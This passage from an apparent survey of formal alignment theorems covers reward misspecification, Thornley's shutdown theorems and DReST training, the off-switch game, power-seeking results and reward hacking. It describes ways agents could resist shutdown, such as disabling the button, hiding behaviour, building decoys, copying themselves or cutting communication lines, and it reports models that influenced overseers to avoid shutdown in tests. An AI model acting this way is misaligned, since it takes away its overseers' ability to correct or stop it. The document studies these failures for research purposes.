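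The results, all from simulation, also bear on Reviewer 1's claim that existing methods come close enough. The two standard assumptions did fairly well on average, but assuming optimality recovered only 8.5 percent of the reward when the person was rational with random noise. The new methods relied on learned planners, which recovered 86 to 87 percent when the person was optimal, compared with 98.1 percent for an exact planner with the right assumption. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that better neural planners would have to come first. The paper that proved the theorem thanks Shah in its acknowledgments and describes an anonymous version of this work as a promising first try.

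Skalse and Abate approached the same difficulty differently, by accepting that every model of human behavior is wrong and asking which errors are harmless. Suppose a machine assumes that a reward function $R$ produces the behavior $f(R)$, when $R$ actually produces $g(R)$. The machine observes $g(R_2)$ and infers some $R_1$ with $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$. The error is harmless if every such $R_1$ has the same optimal policies as $R_2$.

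By this standard, a machine that assumes optimal behavior can tolerate no error, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely, can tolerate a great deal. It still finds the right optimal policies as long as the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one. That is also a normative assumption. It is fairly weak, but someone who usually gives in to temptation violates it. If the machine also has to rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy the person's behavior is.

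None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person values later rewards less. Suppose someone walks past a donut shop to reach a restaurant three steps further on. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the restaurant needs to be worth only about 1.4 times as much as the donut. A machine that assumes each step halves the value will infer that the restaurant is worth more than eight times as much. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Their standard is strict, though, because it requires exactly the right optimal policies. They expect a small error in the discount rate to do only a little damage.

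Two later papers continued this work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the all-or-nothing standard with an error threshold and works out how far real behavior may depart from the assumed model before the error exceeds it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors that each standard model tolerates. Reviewer 1 had found this kind of answer lacking, but it draws little on the impossibility theorem. The 2022 paper builds on earlier work about ambiguous rewards. Its survey of related research oddly mentions Armstrong and Mindermann only for trying to learn the behavior model from data, although they had proved that behavioral data can't determine that model.

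The theorem's logic extends to the human feedback used to train language models, because choosing between two answers is also behavior. Someone who picks the more flattering answer may value flattery or may have been misled by it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), written by 32 researchers, surveys the weaknesses of this kind of training but does not propose a new method of inferring preferences.

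Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem in the introduction to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* as one reason people find it so difficult to specify what they want, then turn to the dangers of optimizing an imperfect proxy. Their mathematics does not use the theorem. They also omit its main condition in the introduction, where they write that nobody can infer preferences from behavior alone, although their related-work section correctly limits the claim to irrational agents. Without that condition, a reader might think the theorem rules out inferring preferences even from people known to be rational.

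## Theorems about agents that can be shut down

Engineers want to be able to stop a machine that has the wrong reward function, because nobody can be certain of giving it the right one. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, set four conditions for a correctable machine, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The machine tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. As it develops, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or turn it off.

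Even the first condition is hard to meet by adjusting scores. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down. It then has a reason to disable its shutdown button. Raising the score for shutting down to 12 would instead give the agent a reason to press the button, so its designers would have to make the two scores exactly equal to remove both reasons.

Armstrong had proposed producing the tie with a correcting term, which adds the points the agent would otherwise lose by shutting down, in this case 6, to its score for shutting down. Soares and colleagues found several faults with this. Because the agent scores 10 either way, it loses nothing if the button stops working, and it won't give up even a tenth of a point to repair it. It may also gain by "managing the news", which means arranging in advance to shut down after bad news and resist shutdown after good news. Soares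 and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they had studied met all their conditions.

### Thornley's three theorems

Their formal results concerned agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents in *The shutdown problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

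The first theorem concerns an agent that can try to prevent the press, leave the button alone, or press it. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Press | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

The agent prevents the press. If the two values were the other way round, it would press the button.

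The theorem does not need these numbers, or any utilities at all. It needs six weaker conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead when it works out what an action will lead to.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- Moving probability between prospects that it regards as equally good makes no difference to it.
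- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers better odds of getting the prospect it prefers.

Any agent that meets these conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it has the opposite preference. Because the agent does not care about tampering as such, the three actions lead to the same two prospects with different odds, and the last condition makes it choose the action with the best odds of the prospect it prefers.

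A critic could fairly call this close to common sense, but the list of conditions is useful because anyone who expects a capable agent to leave its button alone has to say which condition the agent violates or explain why it has no preference about the button.

Thornley's second theorem shows that such a lack of preference will be rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It may shut down early or late, having found from zero to five facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least when the shutdown time is the same. Each early outcome can then tie with at most one late outcome, because finding one more fact breaks the tie. Of the 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference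 in at least 30.

The third theorem shows that a patient agent will tamper even when doing so takes a lot of time and energy. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow. Suppose also that, once it has found 50 facts today, it does not care whether it shuts down before tomorrow or spends tomorrow finding nothing. Then it would rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and shut down before tomorrow, so it would give up a day's work to avoid being shut down.

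The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to tamper with its shutdown. An agent with no patience would be nearly useless, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and the ability to turn the agent off. The theorem does not show that the agent will have a way to tamper that requires only a sacrifice it would make. For anyone who wants to rely on impatient agents, Thornley treats the open question as whether people can keep the required sacrifice larger than that.

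### Choosing a condition to drop

Thornley gives a practical reason for stating so many conditions. He writes that the theorems "can guide our search for solutions", because people can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. He therefore asks of each condition whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help. In Dardashti's terms, he keeps the goal and looks for an assumption to reject.

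Thornley at first found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. An agent that can't think one step ahead is hardly useful. Armstrong's correcting term violates the first condition by making the agent's preferences depend on the available options, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues described. Training the agent to dislike tampering is the natural choice, but Thornley doubts anyone could tell whether the training had worked. He was already exploring another candidate, completeness, which the second and third theorems require.

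In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) explains incomplete preferences with an ice cream example. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If pistachio and mint were exactly tied, the person would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. They don't, so they have a gap in their preferences between pistachio and mint.

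Thornley proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, meaning everything that happens to it up to its shutdown. The agent would still rank lives of the same length. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. However much a longer life was improved, the agent would not prefer it to a shorter one.

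Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. An agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter life would therefore seem to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that an agent in the real world always chooses between gambles in which every length of life has some chance of occurring, never between lives of known length. For these gambles he derives a different rule, Neutrality, under which an agent never gives anything up just to change the odds of shutting down at one time or another. The key assumption is that a competent agent won't make a sacrifice to shift probability among prospects if it has no preference between any two of them. For example, a customer with no preference among the flavors on a prize wheel won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias it.

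One of his examples is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can pay one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices within each column and allows shutdown, because that gives one more paperclip in both columns. People can therefore turn the neutral agent off even though its goal is useless to them.

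The argument requires resistance to have some downside for the agent, and Thornley discusses cases where it doesn't. An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the location is convenient. Or it might treat having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips in that case. He thinks the resistance in these cases would either be accidental or take little effort and be easy to notice.

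The problem of managing the news also recurs in Thornley's proposal. In another of his cases, an agent earning money for its user is waiting for a coin toss. After one result, a further step of work would earn nothing. After the other, it would earn $3, but the agent will probably shut down first. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot to resist shutdown if the $3 is available. This would raise its average earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33 and leave its earnings given early shutdown at $2. A neutral agent builds the robot if doing so is free. Thornley replies that it won't be free. Under the fuller version of his rule, which adds up the average earnings for each shutdown time, any price above about 42 cents deters the agent. The proposal therefore still depends on people keeping such arrangements expensive.

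### Whether incomplete preferences lead to dominated choices

Philosophers and economists often defend completeness with an argument called a money pump. Suppose the fact-finder is due to shut down late with five facts. It has no preference between that and shutting down early with three, so it may accept a swap. It also has no preference between the early shutdown and a late one with four facts, so it may swap again. It now has four facts when it could have kept five. This is a dominated choice, meaning another choice would have left the agent better off by its own preferences.

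The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Sami Petersen drew different conclusions from such cases. Wentworth suggested in 2019 that an agent without a preference keeps what it has, which blocks both swaps. But an agent that always does this also misses improvements. If it starts with four facts, it refuses the early shutdown even when the next offer would be five facts. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such missed gains give an agent a reason to commit to certain trades in advance, and that these commitments tend to complete its preferences. This would defeat Thornley's proposal, because the second theorem applies to agents with complete preferences.

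Petersen, also in 2023, gave a formal rule that lets an agent with incomplete preferences avoid dominated choices. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans and does not continue with one that would leave it worse off than another plan it could have followed. The fact-finder may keep its five facts or accept the early shutdown, but if it accepts the shutdown, it will not then switch to four facts. Thornley makes a similar point about "resolute choice", which means making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers call this irrational because it lets the past affect present choices. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

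Petersen is right on the logical question, because one working rule shows that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated choices. Wentworth and Lorell's worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, because the existence of a rule doesn't show that training will produce an agent that follows it, or that the agent will keep following it once it can modify itself. Thornley concedes that neutral agents also violate a second standard axiom, independence, and that money pumps that exploit this violation could lead them to change their own preferences. He expects such changes to require substantial resources and be easy to notice, but this is a forecast about future machines and doesn't follow from his theorems.

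### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned the idea into a training method. An agent plays the same short game many times and earns less for a length of life that it has already chosen often. It can't remember which lengths it chose before. In the $i$-th round, its reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

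$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of this length. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of living longer. If there are two lengths and $\lambda$ is 0.9, an agent in its second round earns about 5 percent extra for switching length and loses about 5 percent for repeating itself. Since it can't remember what it did, it does best by choosing at random with equal odds. The method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested it on simple agents that each learned a single small grid.

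Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, asked whether the training carries over to grids the agent has never seen. In one example, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets one more move and can reach a coin worth 4. An ideal agent would step on the button half the time, collecting the coin worth 4 when it does and the coin worth 2 when it doesn't.

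Cullen and colleagues measured two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of life it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, in bits. With two lengths available, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses both equally often. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others:

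| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues had expected the DReST agents to be more neutral, but not more useful. The agents with the ordinary reward did better than the DReST agents on the training grids and worse on the new ones, so the researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

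They also trained a small language model on written versions of these choices. In 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and never anything worse. A further test of 100 prompts was closer to the real concern because the model could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. A model trained with the ordinary reward did so 91 percent of the time, and the DReST model 47 percent. This is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to pick between two options at random would score about the same as the DReST model, while a neutral agent would never give anything up to avoid shutdown.

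A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test on two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each prompt, the model could accept lower-quality work in exchange for a better chance of a late shutdown. Before DReST training, the average probability of making this choice was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. After training, it was 0.30 and 0.23. Both results are well below one half, so random choice does not explain them, but they are also well above zero. Llama also began to avoid influencing its shutdown even when influencing it would have improved its work no matter when shutdown came, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule against affecting the timing at all.

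### What the remedy costs

Thorstad objects that DReST makes agents worse at their jobs. In the example grid, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the later coin were worth 400, the first agent would collect 400 and the neutral one would average 201. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it is measured only against the best the agent could have done in a life of the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but they don't use it, because an agent that did well on that measure would prefer longer lives.

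Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that paying taxes is pointless because, whether or not he goes to jail for nonpayment, he will be better off having kept the money. This reasoning overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, the owner would rather have kept the $10, but he should pay if paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley points out that this depends on the owner preferring the loss of $10 to a smashed windshield. A neutral agent has no such preference between late and early shutdown, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

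That shows the agent is consistent, but its user may still care a lot about when it shuts down. In Thornley's own example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, after which it will almost certainly go on to earn another $100, or it can steal $2, after which it will almost certainly shut down. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3. A neutral agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley admits that neutral agents are reckless in this way, but replies that they will at least let people turn them off, and that their owners can then retrain them to avoid theft.

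Thorstad is right that the remedy has a drawback, and Thornley largely agrees. The grid is a poor measure of how serious the drawback is, though, because a neutral agent in the real world would face gambles and would not pick the length of its life at random. The theft example is a better measure. Whether the remedy is still worth adopting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and Thorstad thinks the theorems provide little evidence about that.

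### Agents that nobody has asked to stop

People who argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, often meet the objection that someone would simply turn the system off. Thorstad considers whether the shutdown problem answers this objection. He says they have to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that, when about to cause a catastrophe, would stop if asked. Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to.

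A shutdown request can change what an agent prefers by changing what it believes. Suppose an agent values running normally at 10, causing a catastrophe at −100, and shutting down at 4. If it estimates a 1 percent chance that staying on will cause a catastrophe, staying on has an expected value of 8.9, so it prefers to stay on. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 10 percent, the expected value falls to −1, so it prefers to shut down.

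A request to stop can also change what disabling the button means to the agent, because disabling it now defies the request. An agent that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and defying the request, so it violates the third condition of Thornley's theorem, that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button.

Both points are consistent with the theorem. In the numerical example, all six conditions can still hold, and the agent will now press the button, as the theorem correctly predicts. Thornley would count that as a failure, because he wants agents that neither prevent nor cause a button press. Thorstad drops the requirement that agents not cause one, since he sees no harm in an agent that turns itself off to avert a catastrophe. His other point rejects one of the theorem's conditions, which is what Thornley invited readers to do.

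Thornley had considered that condition and doubted that training could remove it reliably. Engineers could punish an agent for blocking its shutdown button until it stopped. But the agent could still resist shutdown in other ways, such as hiding its behavior, talking people out of pressing the button, building a decoy, or making copies of itself that ignore the signal. Training against each of these tricks might teach the agent to avoid only those tricks, without giving it a general aversion to tampering. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent later found an opportunity far better than any it had met in training. Thornley argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

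Thorstad replies that engineers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore an emphatic request to stop. He writes that his dog is disobedient at times but "will not eat me". Similarly, it may well be hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but it doesn't follow that agents will care so little about people that they would behave this way.

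This succeeds as a criticism of arguments about catastrophe. We can use the theorem to predict what an agent with a given preference will do, but not which preferences training will produce. Some language models have resisted shutdown in artificial experimental settings, but clearer instructions often reduced or removed the behavior.

Thorstad's argument also has a gap. His analysis begins when the request arrives, but the task as he states it includes not trying to prevent requests. An agent that expects a request can act before anyone makes it, for instance by cutting a communication line. At that point it still has the preferences that Thornley's theorem describes, and whether it acts on them depends on whether it wants to know what people think.

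### The off-switch game

Thorstad relies here on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described in 2017. In this game, a robot has the goal of doing what a human wants but is uncertain what that is, so it has a reason to find out. It can carry out its plan, turn itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 7 on average if the human knows whether the plan is good or bad and stops it only when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. Even if the human decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 5.7.

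The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it is 99 percent sure the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, while waiting for the same fallible human is worth about 8.9. A robot that is confident enough, rightly or wrongly, has a reason to act without asking.

Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) identifies two further limits. First, the robot might not value learning. Free information never makes a standard expected-utility maximizer worse off on average, but it might do so for an agent that follows a different decision rule, and such an agent might prefer not to ask. Second, even a robot that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what the human really wants. A tired or badly informed human may give the wrong answer, and the robot may take this into account when deciding whether to wait.

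Neth's objections weaken Thorstad's argument but don't restore the claim that shutdown is difficult. They show that deference is not guaranteed, but not how common it will be. More basically, the robot in the game already has the human's interests as its goal. Thornley's paperclip maker would learn from a shutdown request that people dislike its plan, but would have no reason to expect the plan to produce fewer paperclips. Thorstad says that his opponents have to state and defend the assumption that an agent will be unconcerned with human preferences or badly confused about them. That is reasonable, but anyone who expects a shutdown request to work has to defend the opposite assumption, since the mathematics favors neither.

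### Counting reward functions

Another group of results concerns which preferences are likely. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, an agent might be able to reach six final outcomes, one of which is shutdown. If the outcomes are scored at random, shutdown scores highest only one time in six, so most agents that pursue the best outcome will avoid it.

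In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argued that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges and do not establish that AI systems are likely to seek power in ways that would disempower humanity. One weakness is that engineers do not assign scores at random, so the share of all possible reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained system will avoid it. People make the same objection to Wolpert's theorems, which also average over every conceivable case. Thornley's theorems avoid this problem because they don't count goals.

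Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the argument. They consider an agent in a new situation where one action leads to shutdown and others lead to states that it can revisit. To simplify, they assume that none of the states it can reach from there appeared in its training. If the reward function makes shutdown the best choice, the reward for shutting down must be higher than the reward for any state the agent can revisit, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once and the other reward many times. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the larger one repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.

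For example, suppose shutdown gives a single reward of 20, another state gives 1 on every visit, and the agent values each step's reward a tenth less than the previous step's. Staying in the other state forever is worth 10 in total, so the agent chooses shutdown. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and staying worth 200, so the agent stays. The same swap turns any reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors staying. With nine such states, there are nine different swaps, each producing a different reward function. If all these reward functions are equally likely, the agent chooses shutdown at most one time in ten.

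According to Thorstad, the argument does rest on the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in the situations it met in training. He finds this implausible. A person who has learned that stealing is wrong applies this to new kinds of pets. When they first come across an unattended albino snake, the many things they could do with it don't make them more likely to steal it. Language models also learn general features such as theft and danger, so a model that would decline to steal a garden snake will probably decline to steal an albino one. An agent that has learned to honor requests to stop may likewise honor one in a situation it has never met.

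Thorstad is right about this assumption. The swap changes only rewards that training never tested, so the proof assumes that the agent learns nothing in training about new situations, which is false of current systems. The proof still gives a worst-case result, that an agent can behave well in training and avoid shutdown in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar do not claim that such situations are common or that they would involve a catastrophe.

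Generalization can also lead an agent to resist shutdown. An agent rewarded in training for finishing its tasks may treat a request to stop as another obstacle. Thorstad accepts a related concern, that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and agrees with proposals to add more. Experiments can test whether that helps by training agents on some kinds of shutdown request and testing them on others.

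## Formal versions of Goodhart's law

The shutdown theorems take an agent's preferences as given. In practice, engineers shape those preferences by training on a proxy, and Goodhart's law describes how a proxy tends to fail once it is optimized. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated this in 1997 as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

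A theorem about Goodhart's law could be useful if it showed when a measure fails, how badly, or which measures remain reliable. Proving the law may still seem pointless because almost nobody disputes it, and critics would be right to call a theorem obvious if it only restated the saying.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four mechanisms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy differs from the goal, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. In causal Goodhart, changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal, as when someone cools the thermometer to treat a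 fever. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy.

### Leaving out part of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot that optimizes an incomplete proxy for what a person wants. The world has $L$ attributes, and the person always wants more of each, but the proxy includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

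Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimization might go like this:

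| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The starting amounts here are illustrative, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the same pattern. True utility rises at first as the system optimizes the proxy, then levels off and falls below its starting value. This happened whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

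Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy. They call this "not surprising" and point out that the final state need not be bad.

The second theorem gives the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy eventually does serious harm. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that the resource limit allows and in which the person has at least $u$ must be bounded, so that no attribute can go to infinity or minus infinity while the person keeps at least $u$. If this condition holds, then for any $u$, however low, a robot that keeps improving its proxy will bring the person down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

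The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those that give the person at least $u$. The robot can still raise the score by giving up some of an omitted attribute, so a robot that keeps optimizing must leave this set of states. Conversely, when the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that keeps returning the person to some fixed level of utility or better, however long the robot optimizes it.

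In the recommendation example, the loss is small because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. The dramatic conclusion requires attributes that can fall much further, and the theorem can't show that real ones can. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes the related criticism that none of the existing papers on Goodhart's law examines which models would be informative about outcomes as bad as extinction.

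Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or the person can keep rewriting the proxy, each time naming the attributes where extra resources would do the most good. In the example, a person who revised the proxy when all four amounts reached 5 could keep the full 20.

### "Obvious" results and "accepted lore"

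In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer restated each theorem in ordinary language to show how simple it was. The second theorem became, roughly, that going arbitrarily far must ruin utility unless one can go arbitrarily far without ruining it. The reviewer was "torn whether it is a plus or a minus" that the results came down to such simple intuitions, and thought that strong assumptions hidden in the notation made the paper seem more general than it was.

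The old objection that a theorem assumes its conclusion is partly fair here, since the condition on bounded sets is close to the conclusion. But the condition concerns only the person's utility and the resource limit, not the proxy. The theorem therefore shows that when the condition holds, no choice of which attributes to include in the proxy will help, a result the reviewer's paraphrase leaves out.

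Reviewer 2 wrote that "it would seem obvious" that one can easily create examples in which a partly specified utility leaves the user much worse off. The theorem is stronger because it covers every incomplete proxy in the worlds it describes. Reviewer 2 made a better point by asking how the model related to existing models of human choice and to reinforcement learning, where a realistic problem may have millions of states.

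Reviewer 3 was glad to see a formal version of Stuart Russell's informal argument that a system optimizing some variables will often set the others to extreme values. The reviewer objected to the remedies. A robot that must hold every unmentioned attribute constant would have to keep cutting a growing tree to stop its height from changing. To know which attributes matter most at each moment, the designers would need the person's true utility function, in which case they could give it to the robot. The reviewer also noticed that the paper claimed interaction was necessary but had shown only that it was sufficient. The later version claims only that some interaction is "desirable".

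Reviewer 4 found the analysis interesting but of "low significance", because it assumed an AI that can do arbitrary tasks, while real systems have narrow tasks and engineers test their objectives. This description of real systems was reasonable for most systems in 2020, but it is much less accurate now that language models work as agents on open-ended tasks.

Two of the four reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied, Reviewer 1 because the authors planned to simplify the mathematics and Reviewer 4 because they had offered to connect the work to a near-term problem. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer acknowledged the doubts about realism but asked for more theory papers that start discussion by "formalizing accepted lore". Although the reviewers called the results obvious and unrealistic, the conference accepted the paper, partly because it proved something people already believed. The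 reviewers' complaints had little to do with novelty, and Reviewer 1 knew of no similar earlier work.

### Proxies that can't mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) drop the assumptions about resources in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and ask whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe to optimize. NeurIPS published the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

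They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If a proxy and the goal are unhackable, changing the policy in a way that raises the proxy never lowers the goal. This condition holds for two uninteresting kinds of proxy. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the goal does.

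"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point. If the robot can only clean a room completely or not at all, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, even though it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The one omitted room can never be worth more than a room the proxy counts. A proxy that counts only the attic isn't safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

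The safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to toss a coin, then clean the attic on heads and do nothing on tails, and another is to always clean the kitchen. The proxy scores the coin-toss policy higher, at 0.5 against 0, but its true value is lower, at 0.5 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all stochastic ones (those that may choose at random), then any two reward functions that are unhackable and not trivial must be equivalent. The abstract slightly overstates the result, because it mentions only the case where one function is constant and leaves out the case where the two are equivalent.

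The proof is easiest for an agent that can pick a whole policy at random at the start. If two reward functions never rank two policies in opposite orders, they must share a best policy and a worst one, so every other policy can be scored under each function from 0 percent for the worst to 100 percent for the best. Suppose a policy scores 60 percent under one function and 40 percent under the other. An agent that picks the best policy half the time and the worst policy half the time scores 50 percent under both. The original policy ranks above this mixture under the first function and below it under the second, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must have the same score under both functions, which makes them equivalent. For agents that choose afresh at every step, the proof is harder and uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each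 action in each situation.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a continuous range of them. It still holds if an engineer considers only good policies, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each restriction leaves such a range. It therefore covers language models, whose policies are stochastic.

For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that some interesting safe proxy always exists, though their theorem needed a small correction. If there are only two policies and the goal ranks one above the other, every proxy must rank them equally, rank them as the goal does or reverse the goal's ranking, so no interesting safe proxy is possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation, do not all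 lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility for world models, the learned simulations in which some agents plan, and finds that there is no such guarantee for these models even with finitely many policies.

The theorem goes well beyond Goodhart's law, since someone who accepts the law might still expect a proxy that omits only minor details to be safe. However, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the definition is very demanding, and hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single pair of policies ranked in reverse makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find it. In their example, a robot learns to wash dishes. Some policies would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, so the dishwashing proxy is hackable, but nobody needs to worry about the robot finding them.

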